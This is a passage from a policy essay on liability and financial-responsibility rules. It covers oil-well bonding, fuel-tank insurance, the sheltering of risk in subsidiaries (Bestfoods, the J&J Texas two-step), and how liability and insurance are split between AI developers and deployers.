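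The gap is proportionally wider for small reactors. Total liability for a reactor below 100 megawatts is limited to $560 million. The required insurance is at most $74 million, and the government pays for damages above the insured amount, up to the limit. The public therefore provides at least $486 million of the protection.

The government also covers launch companies above their insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, or about $4 billion today. In the illustrative launch, if an accident did $1 billion of harm, the insurers would pay $90 million and the government would pay $910 million, if Congress voted the money. Unlike a reactor owner, the company would be liable for anything above the government's limit. Congress grants this cover for only a few years at a time. Its 2015 extension applied to licence applications complete by 30 September 2025, and later applications depend on another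 renewal.

### What happened when Texas enforced bonding

Texas had long let many oil and gas operators avoid posting a bond, but a 2001 law ended this. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) uses the change to measure the effects of a financial responsibility requirement. Under the law, operators could post either $2 per foot of well depth or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more.

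The rule took effect for each firm when its annual licence came up for renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, and firms could not change them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output, in the same month, of firms that already had bonds and similar firms that did not yet need them.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives the estimated share of firms leaving the industry in each March-to-February year.

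| Firms by output | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

After allowing for oil prices and the usual rate of exit, he estimates that the requirement drove out an extra 5% to 7% of firms that year. Neighbouring Louisiana, which did not change its rules, had no similar rise in exits.

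The objection that these requirements drive out small firms is correct, but the firms were very small. A fifth of operators had annual revenue below about $27,000, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million. *Risky business* (2019), a summary from the American Economic Association, the journal's publisher, reports that the firms that left were those with the worst environmental records.

Much of the oil stayed in production under new owners. In the three smallest groups, 15.6% of leases changed hands that year, compared with 9.0% in the years around it. Among their better leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Output from the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% as they became bonded, and most of it moved to larger firms with better records. Boomhower finds that some high-cost production stopped, and suggests that this output may have cost society more than it was worth.

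After the change, the number of orphan wells left by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter across the industry. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) per drilling rig fell by 69%.

The evidence on orphan wells is the strongest of these, because it follows individual firms and the drop coincides with the rule. The blowout figure covers the whole state, and it falls to 51%, with a wide margin of error, when the state is compared with Louisiana. Still, the bonds worked even though they were small compared with the cost of plugging wells. A surety that may lose $25,000 looks at an operator's finances and record before signing, and can turn away firms that a state would have licensed.

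The requirement probably excluded some safe firms too. Checking a tiny operator costs a surety almost as much as checking a large one, so the surety may charge the tiny operator more than its risk justifies or demand the full sum in cash. A regulator could lower the cost of checking by sharing inspection records with sureties.

### Insurance that charges more for old tanks

Bonds and insurance make firms more careful only if the provider charges risky firms more or refuses them. American petrol stations are a good test of this. In the late 1980s new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to prove they could pay for leaks. Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* describes how Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up programmes to subsidise the cost. Owners of rusting tanks could then meet the requirement as cheaply as owners of new ones.

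Michigan closed its programme to new claims in the mid-1990s, so tank owners had to buy private insurance, while Illinois kept its programme. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, followed individual sites over 14 years and compared the change in leaks in the two states. Private insurance cut the frequency of leaks by more than 20%, which meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years in one state. This saved more than $400 million in clean-up costs, or about $130,000 per leak avoided. Insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners closed or replaced them early.

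In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) found that other remedies for fuel tank leaks had failed because small firms could escape fines by going bankrupt and ignored safety rules that regulators did not enforce. An insurer checks each customer because its own money is at stake.

The result depends on leaks being common. Insurers had thousands of past claims showing that old steel tanks leak, and an owner could lower the premium with one well-understood purchase. For a disaster that has never happened, there are no past claims to learn from and no such purchase to reward, so an insurer may charge every firm about the same premium, which gives firms no reason to improve.

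Wyoming is now trying a public alternative for oil wells, a pool that provides bonds for small producers. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026) calls it the first in the country. The state had $45 million available to start it, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule* (2025), and small producers account for about 80% of the state's operators and nearly a third of its output. The pool could keep sound small firms in business when private sureties find them too costly to check. But if it charges an operator with idle, leaking wells the same as one with a clean record, it will repeat the mistake of the fuel tank programmes and keep the kind of firm that left Texas in business.

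## How risk is moved into subsidiaries

A capital or insurance requirement applies to a particular company, and a business group can usually choose which of its companies must meet it. Most large businesses are groups, in which a *parent* company owns the shares of many *subsidiaries*. In law the parent is a shareholder like any other, so limited liability protects it if a subsidiary fails, even if the parent chose the subsidiary's directors and took all its profits.

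### A $10 billion group with a $50 million subsidiary

Suppose a group has $10 billion in net assets and wants to start an activity with a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm. The parent could run the activity itself or set up a subsidiary with $50 million. It could also put only $10 million into the subsidiary's shares and lend it the other $40 million, secured by the subsidiary's assets, so that the parent is repaid before victims are paid.

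| Who runs the activity | Victims can collect | Most the group will spend a year to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The parent | $5 billion | $25 million |
| A subsidiary with $50 million of shares | $50 million | $250,000 |
| A subsidiary with $10 million of shares and a $40 million secured loan from the parent | $10 million | $50,000 |

Halving the risk prevents $25 million of expected harm a year in every row. With the subsidiary in place, the group has only 1% of the harm at stake. If doubling the spending on care halves the chance of an accident, as assumed earlier, the group would spend a tenth of the amount that minimizes the combined cost of care and expected harm, and that combined cost would be about five times its minimum. A bankruptcy court can rank a parent's loan behind other debts if the parent has behaved unfairly, so the arrangement in the last row is riskier for the group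 than it looks.

The group may have more to lose than the subsidiary's assets. If an accident would end a business whose future profits are worth $400 million, the group's stake rises to $450 million, and it would pay up to $2.25 million a year to halve the risk. Victims would still collect only the subsidiary's $50 million in assets. They usually cannot recover profits that the subsidiary has already paid to its parent, unless it paid them when it was insolvent or about to become so.

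Banks moved assets into conduits but kept the risk of loss, so regulators could fix the rule by treating each conduit as part of its bank. This group instead moves the risk into a subsidiary and keeps the profit. Its published accounts probably include the subsidiary already, but victims cannot claim the $10 billion of assets those accounts show. Supervisors worried that banks would rescue their conduits, whereas here the worry is that the parent will not rescue its subsidiary.

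### When courts disregard the subsidiary

American courts pierce the corporate veil where the owner has abused the company, for example by committing fraud through it or by treating its bank account as the owner's own. A shortage of capital is rarely enough by itself. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a taxi in New York sued a man who held shares in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the $10,000 of insurance that the law then required. The state's highest court ruled that the companies' limited assets and insurance did not by themselves make the shareholder liable, and said that if the required insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it.

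A parent can also be liable for what it did itself. The leading American case, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), arose under CERCLA, the 1980 law that makes anyone who owned or operated a polluted site pay to clean it up. The government wanted CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, to pay for a site where its defunct subsidiary Ott Chemical had made chemicals. Lower courts disagreed about when a parent counts as an operator. Some required only that the parent had the power to control the subsidiary, others required that it had exercised control, and others required grounds for piercing the corporate veil.

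The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the two broader tests for parent liability. Cannon and Michaels (2003) explain in *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* that the government can still hold a parent liable by piercing the corporate veil or by showing that the parent itself operated the polluting facility. The law firm Venable (1998) explained that, to operate a facility, a parent or its agent must manage or conduct activities connected with the leakage or disposal of waste. Appointing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budgets and setting general policies are normal for an owner and do not make the parent liable.

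The test gives a parent a reason to keep its own safety experts away from a dangerous plant. The Court sent the case back partly because a CPC manager who held no post at Ott had been conspicuously involved in handling its environmental problems. A parent that had ignored those problems would have been less likely to be held liable. English law creates a similar incentive, since a parent that takes over or supervises a subsidiary's dangerous work may owe a duty of care to the people nearby.

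Courts sometimes hold parent companies liable. In November 2025 the High Court in London, applying Brazilian law, found the mining group BHP liable for the 2015 collapse of a dam in Brazil. The dam belonged to a joint venture in which BHP held half the shares.

### Small companies in hazardous industries

If companies use separate incorporation to escape liability, dangerous work should move into small firms when liability grows. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined whether this happened in the United States between 1967 and 1980, when courts made it easier to sue over diseases that appear years after exposure. A large company can give a small one the task that exposes workers to a carcinogen, and the small company can pay out its profits and close before anyone falls ill. State laws commonly let creditors pursue a dissolved company's former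 shareholders for only three to five years, so a patient whose cancer takes twenty years to develop has nobody to sue.

Ringleb and Wiggins found that small firms had multiplied faster in hazardous industries than general industrial trends would predict, and attributed a rise of roughly 20% in the number of small corporations to liability. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, accepted the result but noted that Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of these firms were subsidiaries rather than independent companies. A comparison between industries also cannot rule out other causes. For instance, Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, and companies may have contracted out dangerous work because inspectors were less likely to visit small firms.

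In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin later studied the effects of laws that make polluters pay, using differences between states and changes over time. They concluded that small firms, which are partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier production processes, but that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. They also found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of toxic releases, once they allowed for the possibility that states had adopted it in response to their pollution problems. Ringleb and Wiggins' figure of 20% is therefore doubtful, although both studies suggest that riskier activities tend to be concentrated in companies with few assets.

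### What subsidiaries did after Bestfoods

The Bestfoods ruling gives better evidence because it changed the law in only part of the country. In about half of it, federal appeal courts had already required the government to pierce the veil, so parents there gained little. Elsewhere, the ruling gave parents much stronger protection. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two areas from 1994 to 2003, using the chemical releases that plants must report to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their sample covers 6,953 parents with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent in the same year, which controls for anything that affected the whole group, such as a change of chief executive.

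They concentrated on pollution of the ground, because CERCLA clean-ups mostly deal with that.

| Outcome in the area where parents gained protection | Change relative to other plants |
|---|---|
| Ground pollution, all subsidiaries | Up 5% to 9% |
| Ground pollution, subsidiaries of listed parents | Up about 17% |
| Ground pollution, plants with no parent company | No measurable change |
| Changes to production that reduce pollution | Down 15% to 17% |
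| Output and employment | No measurable change |
| Chance of a high-risk credit score | Up about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3% |

The comparison with plants that have no parent is the most convincing part of the design, because a local recession or a change in public attitudes would have affected those plants too, but the ruling could not. Subsidiaries put less effort into modifying equipment and processes, as Shavell's model predicts, and the output figures show that higher production did not cause the rise in their pollution. The rise was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, for which a parent's liability matters most.

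Nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution, so the estimated percentage change depends partly on the statistical method. Akey and Appel therefore repeated the test on plants that had already polluted the ground in 1997 and found an increase of 7.5% to 9.6%. The sample contains only eleven appeal-court regions, which is few for judging statistical significance, although the result holds when any one is left out. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is less certain.

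Investors seem to have noticed the change too. Shares of parent companies with many plants in the affected area gained 0.8% to 1.5% more than those of other parents around the day the Court heard arguments. They did not react to the decision itself, perhaps because the judges' questions had already made the outcome clear.

These findings concern routine pollution, which plants can increase a little at a time, so the study can't show whether companies take more or less care over a single accident that could destroy a subsidiary. They might take more because the subsidiary is valuable, or less because the parent would escape a much larger bill.

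### Single-ship companies

Shipowners commonly put each vessel in a company of its own. The tanker *Erika*, which belonged to a Maltese company with no other ship, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. The ship's insurance provided only about €13 million. Most of the compensation came from an international fund financed by oil importers. In 2012 France's highest court also made the oil company Total, which had chosen the ship, jointly liable for about €200 million of damages.

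A creditor can usually have a court seize a ship to secure a claim, and in many countries can have another ship of the same owner seized instead. Putting each ship in its own company also removes this second option, because the owner has no other ship. South Africa lets creditors seize an *associated ship*, one whose owner is under the same control, so separate companies give much less protection there.

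For oil spills, governments have mostly dealt with shipowning companies that have few assets by requiring insurance for each ship. Under an international convention, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must be insured up to a limit based on its size. Victims may claim directly from the insurer, however little the owning company has. The weakness is the limit, which covered only a small part of the damage from the *Erika* spill.

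### Old wells and new owners

A company that already has a dangerous asset can sell it to a buyer with few assets. Suppose a large oil company has 500 old wells that will earn another $20 million before they run dry and will then cost $50 million to plug. If it keeps them, it loses $30 million. Instead it sells them for $10 million to a new company whose owners put in $1 million of their own on top of the price. The new company collects the $20 million, pays it to its owners and goes bankrupt when the wells have to be plugged.

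The seller is $40 million better off than if it had kept the wells, and the buyer's owners make $9 million. The public has to pay the remaining $49 million, which equals the combined gain of the seller and the buyer's owners. The sale does not make the wells more efficient, because they produce the same oil at the same cost. A bond for the full plugging cost would remove the gain, but bonds have usually been far too small.

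Sales of old wells can also be useful, since a specialist may run them more cheaply or safely. After Texas enforced its bonding rule, production moved from weak operators to stronger ones. To tell useful sales from harmful ones, a regulator could compare the buyer's assets and insurance with the clean-up costs it would take on, and could refuse a transfer if the buyer could not cover those costs.

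### Johnson & Johnson and the Texas two-step

The healthcare company Johnson & Johnson (J&J) tried to separate a liability from its business after the harm had allegedly occurred. Tens of thousands of people claimed that asbestos in its talc-based baby powder had given them cancer. J&J denies that the powder contained asbestos or caused cancer. In October 2021 it used a *divisional merger*, a procedure under Texas law that lets a company divide itself in two and choose which part takes on which debts.

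1. The J&J subsidiary that made the powder, along with Band-Aid and Tylenol, split into two companies. According to Justia's *In re* (2023), one received virtually all the productive business assets.
2. The other, LTL Management, received the talc lawsuits and a contract under which J&J and the new business would fund its payments, up to about $61.5 billion.
3. LTL filed for bankruptcy two days later, which suspended the lawsuits. The court extended the suspension to hundreds of companies that were not bankrupt, including J&J.

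Lawyers call the division and the bankruptcy filing the *Texas two-step*. Because of the funding contract, J&J, unlike the buyer of the wells, had not left claimants with an empty company. J&J stood to gain a single settlement that would bind all claimants, including future ones, and avoid the risk of a jury verdict in each case.

The contract was also why the plan failed. In January 2023 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the bankruptcy because LTL was not in financial distress. The contract let LTL draw $61.5 billion from its parents, and the court called it "an ATM disguised as a contract". LTL filed again about two hours after the first case ended, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported, this time with a contract that offered less support from J&J. In June 2024 the same court upheld the dismissal of the second case, again because LTL was not in distress, according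 to Goldberg Segalla's *Third Circuit Affirms Bankruptcy Court’s Order Dismissing LTL Management*.

J&J made a third attempt in Texas through another subsidiary, Red River Talc, which offered about $9 billion. A bankruptcy judge rejected the plan in spring 2025, and J&J did not appeal. The lawsuits had been on hold for more than three years. One Philadelphia claimant, Gayle Emerson, sued in 2019 and died six months later. Her family won $250,000 in February 2026, according to *Jury* (2026), a report on a website about asbestos claims. The same report lists verdicts of $966 million and $1.5 billion against J&J from late 2025, although judges often reduce awards of that size.

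In July 2026 J&J agreed to pay $5.5 billion to settle the remaining ovarian cancer claims if at least 95% of claimants take part. Associated Press' *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement* (2026) reports that J&J will pay no more than $3 billion of this in 2027 and nothing further until 2028. The sum is lower than the 2025 offer, but the claims had become harder to win. A week earlier a federal judge had told claimants to show why their cases should continue, because their witnesses could not directly link the powder to the claimants' cancers.

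J&J itself bore the cost. Its third-quarter profit fell by 95.9% to $210 million, mainly because of the settlement (Exame, *O que é o 'acordo do talco'*, 2026). The 95% condition was still unresolved in October, and trials over mesothelioma, another cancer, have continued. On 6 November a Massachusetts jury ordered J&J to pay $1.9 million for causing a former user's mesothelioma, though not the user's death (Salvatore, *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer*, 2026).

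Other firms may still be able to use the method despite J&J's defeat. *2 Takeaways From 3rd Circ.'s J&J Bankruptcy Ruling* (Hesse, Robertson and Bell, 2023) points out that the court did not disapprove of the divisional merger itself. Courts in North Carolina have been more lenient. Bestwall, which the paper manufacturer Georgia-Pacific created in the same way, filed for bankruptcy there in 2017 and was still in bankruptcy eight years later.

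A group might promise its subsidiary less money so that the subsidiary really is in distress. But then creditors could challenge the division as a *fraudulent transfer*, a transaction that moved assets out of reach without fair payment and left a company unable to pay its debts. A court can undo such a transaction. This remedy works best for claims that already exist or that the company can foresee, and much less well for an accident that nobody expects.

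### Applying the minimum to the whole group

Bank capital ratios apply to a whole group, but a group-wide test is not enough on its own when the group faces liability. If the law required $1 billion for the activity in the example and tested the whole group, the group would easily pass with its $10 billion, but the subsidiary would still have only $50 million to pay victims.

Applying the capital test to the subsidiary would force the parent to put $1 billion into it. Victims could then collect compensation for 20% of the harm, up from 1%, and under the earlier assumption about care, the group would spend about 45% of what it should on precautions. The requirement is expensive for a group with several dangerous businesses. One with five would have to hold $5 billion in separate companies, even though two accidents in the same year are unlikely.

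A group-wide test is still useful for deciding which firms are covered. Many requirements apply only above a certain size or rise with size, which gives a group a reason to divide one business among several small companies. The regulator can prevent this by counting all companies under common control together before it sets the amount. It should then check that victims can reach the money.

### Parent guarantees

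A guarantee makes the parent's assets available without moving them. If the parent in the example guarantees the full $5 billion, victims can collect everything they are owed, and the group will again pay up to $25 million a year to halve the risk. The same $10 billion can back all five dangerous businesses. A guarantee also removes the perverse effect of Bestfoods, because a parent that will pay anyway has no reason to keep its safety experts away.

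How well a parent's guarantee protects victims depends heavily on its terms. LTL's first funding contract promised $61.5 billion, but J&J and its subsidiaries were able to replace it with a weaker one after the first bankruptcy failed. A statutory guarantee should therefore let victims claim directly from the parent, and the parties should need the regulator's consent to change it. It should also restrict payments to the parent's shareholders after an accident, because the guarantee is worth only what the parent still has.

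Legislators may also set a low limit on what a parent company must pay. When an American bank becomes undercapitalised, the company that owns it must guarantee the bank's recovery plan, but only up to 5% of the bank's assets. Such a low limit is tolerable only where an insurance fund covers the rest, as with bank deposits.

A parent company's guarantee cannot fully cover harm that exceeds the whole group's assets, and it adds little if the subsidiary makes up most of the group. It can also be hard to enforce against a foreign parent, so the regulator may want part of the money held in its own country as cash or insurance.

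### Liability that follows a transferred asset

The law can make either the buyer or the seller of a dangerous business liable for harm from its past operations. Buyer liability is called *successor liability*. Some American states apply it to a buyer that continues the seller's product line, even if the contract of sale excludes the old liabilities. Hansmann and Kraakman note that owners can avoid it by closing the company and selling its machines and buildings separately. Successor liability also fails when the buyer has no money, as in the example of the wells.

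A seller that stays liable has a reason to check that the buyer can pay. In the wells example, the oil company would still owe the $49 million if the new owner went bankrupt, so it would gain nothing by choosing a financially weak buyer. The United States keeps sellers liable in this way for offshore wells on federal leases. Apache, an oil company, sold its shallow-water business in the Gulf of Mexico to Fieldwood Energy in 2013. Fieldwood went bankrupt in 2020, and in 2021 Apache recorded a loss of about $446 million for the cost of closing wells it no longer owned.

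Sellers object that they may have to pay for mistakes made by someone they don't control. The law can address this by limiting their liability to hazards that existed when they sold, and by letting them insist on a bond or trust fund from the buyer, as Apache had done. Conversely, some buyers of polluted land will leave it unused if they might have to clean up earlier owners' pollution, so Congress exempted certain buyers from this liability in 2002. Exempting buyers does less harm if earlier owners are still liable and can afford to pay for the cleanup.

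### Paying injured people first

If victims ranked ahead of secured lenders, they would collect $50 million instead of $10 million from the subsidiary with the $40 million loan. Lenders would also have to worry about accidents. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) studied a 2008 American ruling, *Apex Oil*, that made it harder for companies to escape certain clean-up duties through bankruptcy and left their creditors to bear more of the cost. For firms near bankruptcy that released the chemicals concerned, bond prices fell and loans became more expensive, and those firms then polluted less.

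In 2019, the Supreme Court of Canada likewise held that the trustee of Redwater Energy, a bankrupt oil producer, could not abandon the company's worthless wells and use the money from the good ones to repay its bank. The company's assets had to go towards cleaning up the wells first.

Priority redistributes only what the subsidiary has, which in the example is 1% of the harm. It addresses borrowing that strips a company of its assets, but not a parent that put in too little money to begin with. Lenders may also respond by refusing credit to useful firms or by letting owners put in less of their own money. This danger led Che and Spier to protect loans that the business needs.

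### Making shareholders pay in proportion

Hansmann and Kraakman would end limited liability for accidents but keep it for debts to lenders and suppliers, who can negotiate. Shareholders would pay whatever the company could not, in proportion to their shares. The parent of a wholly owned subsidiary would owe the entire shortfall, which is $4.95 billion in the example.

If the parent could not pay either, its own shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their shares. Suppose the harm were $15 billion and the parent had $10 billion. An investor with $100,000 of the parent's $10 billion of shares would lose the shares and also owe 0.001% of the remaining $5 billion, which is $50,000. Because nobody has to pay for a poorer shareholder under this rule, investors need not check one another's wealth. They would need to if each could be made to pay the whole debt.

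Critics doubt that victims could collect from a large public company's shareholders. LoPucki objects in *Against Limited Liability* that it would take thousands of lawsuits. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that a state court would often lack authority over shareholders in other states, although she accepted that federal law could solve this. Joseph Grundfest argued that shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors whom courts could not reach. Hansmann and Kraakman answered Alexander and Grundfest, in part with *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, and saw the debate's turn to procedure as progress. Grundfest's objection is harder to answer, because shareholders need only find a buyer abroad.

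Schley objects that limited liability is a "phantom problem", since there are few examples of companies that failed to pay the people they injured. A figure from Hansmann and Kraakman seems to support him. Of about 350,000 business policies at the insurer Aetna, only about 100 claims a year used up the whole cover.

But that count probably misses many underpaid victims. In their example, a firm with $10 million of assets and $50 million of insurance causes $150 million of damage, and the victim has a two-thirds chance of winning in court. A trial is worth $40 million to the victim, two-thirds of the $60 million available, so the victim has reason to accept an offer of $45 million. The insurer's records then show a claim settled within the policy limit, although the claim would have been worth $100 million, two-thirds of the $150 million in damage, against a firm able to pay. Lyondell Chemical,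 Asarco and Chemtura are plainer cases of non-payment. All three went bankrupt facing environmental claims of more than $2 billion each, and the EPA recovered a fraction.

LoPucki would place liability on whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act, which would usually take only one lawsuit. This rule works well for subsidiaries because a parent is easy to find and most of the usual reasons for limited liability do not apply to it. The parent already supervises the subsidiary and does not need the protection that a small investor does. A parent that sold the subsidiary before the accident would still be liable for what it did while in control.

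A corporate group can avoid controlling the firm that does its dangerous work by hiring an independent contractor. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Hansmann and Kraakman note, Shell announced plans to use independent contractors to carry its crude oil. A rule about parent companies does not apply to a contractor that has no parent, so minimum capital and reserve requirements have to apply to whoever carries on the activity.

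## How risk is moved to deployers and other customers

A company can also pass risk to its customers through its sales contract, which can limit what the company owes if the product causes harm and can even require the buyer to pay claims against the company. Sellers of machinery, chemicals and software have long used such terms. They matter especially for artificial intelligence (AI), because a few *developers* build the most capable systems and thousands of *deployers* use them in their own businesses or products. The deployer usually deals with the people who might get hurt, and is often much smaller than the developer.

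### The terms that move liability

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a standard contract for business customers, the *Commercial Terms of Service*. It contains all the usual terms for shifting risk, including *indemnities*, which are promises to pay claims that outsiders bring against the other party.

| Term | What it does | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Damage cap | Limits what one party can recover from the other | "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months" |
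| Exclusion | Rules out some kinds of damages altogether | No indirect losses, such as lost profits or data |
| Disclaimer | Withdraws promises about quality | Services and outputs come "as is" |
| Use restriction | Forbids certain uses | Customers and their users must follow a usage policy |
| Indemnity from the customer | Makes the customer pay claims against the developer | Covers the customer's data and forbidden uses |
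| Indemnity to the customer | Makes the developer pay claims against the customer | Covers intellectual property claims only |

Suppose a small firm pays $20,000 a year for a model and uses it to run an advice service. The service gives someone dangerous advice, and a court orders the firm to pay $1 million. The firm blames a defect in the model. Under the cap it can recover at most $20,000 from the developer, whether it sues for breach of contract, negligence or strict product liability. It may recover nothing, because a court might treat the $1 million as an indirect loss.

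If the firm had broken the usage policy and the injured person had sued the developer instead, the firm would owe the developer the whole award. The liability cap protects both parties but does not apply to indemnities, so the customer's promise to pay for harm from forbidden uses has no limit. Use restrictions can also prevent harm if the developer enforces them, and Anthropic may suspend customers who break them.

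The copyright indemnity moves risk back to the developer. If an author sues a paying customer because Claude's output copied a book or because Anthropic trained Claude on it, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any award, again without a cap. Exceptions include cases where the customer altered the output or should have known that the use infringed someone's rights. Google and IBM offer similar protection, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, but users of free versions generally do not get it. OpenAI and Microsoft announced copyright promises in 2023.

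A developer knows what it trained a model on, so it can judge the copyright risk better than its customers can. The same reasoning would support an indemnity for injuries caused by a defect in the model, but Anthropic's terms do not include one.

Courts do not enforce every cap on damages. California law governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, and in 2025 the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. When both parties are businesses, courts usually enforce a cap on damages for ordinary carelessness.

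### Why a contract cannot bind an injured stranger

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot never agreed to the developer's liability cap, so she can sue both the developer and the deployer for all her losses. She still has to prove that each is liable.

The contract between a developer and a deployer affects which of them bears the cost of damages. Suppose a court awards an injured person $1 million against both firms and finds the developer 70% at fault. Without a contract, the developer would normally pay $700,000 and the deployer $300,000. If the deployer had given the developer a full indemnity, the developer could claim its $700,000 back from the deployer. If the injured person collected the whole $1 million from the deployer, a contractual cap on the developer's liability might stop the deployer from recovering the developer's share.

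A deployer's indemnity protects the developer only up to the amount the deployer can pay. If a victim is owed $1 million and collects all of the deployer's $300,000, the developer must pay the other $700,000 and cannot recover it from anyone. A developer that expects such claims therefore has a reason to require its customers to carry insurance. It has much less reason to do so if victims find it too hard to sue the developer, because they can then collect only from the deployer.

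### One developer and 1,000 deployers

Suppose 1,000 small firms use the same model. Each has $1 million of liability insurance and no other assets that victims could collect, and the victims cannot make the developer pay. The table compares three outcomes.

| Event | Total harm | Insurance that pays | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm has a separate accident costing $800,000 | $800 million | $800 million | Nothing |
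| One fault in the model does $5 million of harm at every firm | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| One firm's use of the model does $5 billion of harm | $5 billion | $1 million | $4.999 billion |

The deployers' insurance works well for the separate accidents. When the harm comes from the shared fault, victims get 20% of what they are owed. When the harm comes through a single firm, they get 0.02%, because the other 999 firms did nothing wrong and their insurers owe nothing.

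Even the $1 billion may be optimistic if a few insurers wrote most of the policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He was more worried that a failure in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

Raising every deployer's cover to $5 million would, on paper, pay for the harm from the shared fault, but it would pay only 0.1% of a $5 billion harm caused by one deployer. Nobody knows in advance which deployer will cause such a harm, so the law would have to make each of them insure for $5 billion, or $5 trillion in total. A single $5 billion requirement on the developer would cover either disaster, provided that victims could claim against the developer.

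### Insurance policies that exclude AI

The example assumes that the firms' policies cover harm involving AI. Many American businesses rely on *commercial general liability* insurance, and insurers can now use standard wording to exclude generative AI from this coverage. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes the forms that most American commercial insurers use, made three optional exclusions available in January 2026.

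- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big “I”, an association of insurance agents. That definition is broad enough to include a chatbot or a program that writes code. If a firm's chatbot gave advice that injured a customer, a policy with CG 40 47 would not cover the firm, but a policy with CG 40 48 still would. If 400 of the 1,000 firms had CG 40 47 in their policies, $600 million of insurance would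 be available for the shared fault instead of $1 billion.

By late 2026 insurers had filed to use such exclusions far more often than they appear to have used them. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* (November 2026) reports that they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by the middle of the year, or about 48 per state, and describes the rollout so far as limited. A filing lets an insurer use a form but does not require it to, and AIG told a state regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately. In July a Verisk executive who helped write the three forms told Insurance Journal (2026) that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The law firm Jones Day's *A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) points out that many traditional policies still cover AI losses.

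The early filings of AI exclusions are more worrying for large disasters than for small ones. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that about 40% of the AI exclusions filed between January and late April were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a firm's main policy runs out. A firm may keep its first $1 million of cover for AI claims and lose the rest.

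Specialist insurers have begun to sell separate AI cover to businesses. Some of these policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain, which could exclude most large language models. A law that requires deployers to buy insurance should therefore require the policy to cover AI. Like the American truck rules, it could also make the insurer pay victims even where the policy excludes the accident.

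### Should the deployer or the developer pay?

The deployer decides what the model is used for. The same model can write jokes or help a nurse set the dose of a drug, and the hospital knows much better than the developer which patients are at risk and whether anyone checks the answers. If the developer had to pay for every careless use, it might raise prices for careful customers too, or refuse to serve hospitals. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held a deployer liable for a small loss when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

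The developer decides how the model is trained and tested. It can fix a fault for all customers at once, and it may notice a pattern of failures across many customers before any one of them does. Deployers usually cannot inspect the model, and an update can change its behaviour overnight. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can also monitor for dangerous uses and stop them.

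If only the deployers are liable, the developer can lose money by making its model safer, even when the improvement would prevent far more harm than it costs. Suppose each of the 1,000 firms has a 1% chance a year of causing $5 million of harm. By spending $8 million a year on better testing, the developer could halve that chance at every firm, preventing $25 million of expected harm a year. But each deployer has only $1 million of cover at stake, so it would pay at most $5,000 a year more for the safer model. The developer would receive at most $5 million a year in extra revenue, less than the $8 million cost of testing, even if customers could see exactly how much safer the model had become.

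Each deployer could also halve its own risk by spending $2,000 a year to have someone check the outputs. If only the developer is liable, a deployer saves nothing by doing this. It will skip the check unless the developer can require it and find out whether it happens.

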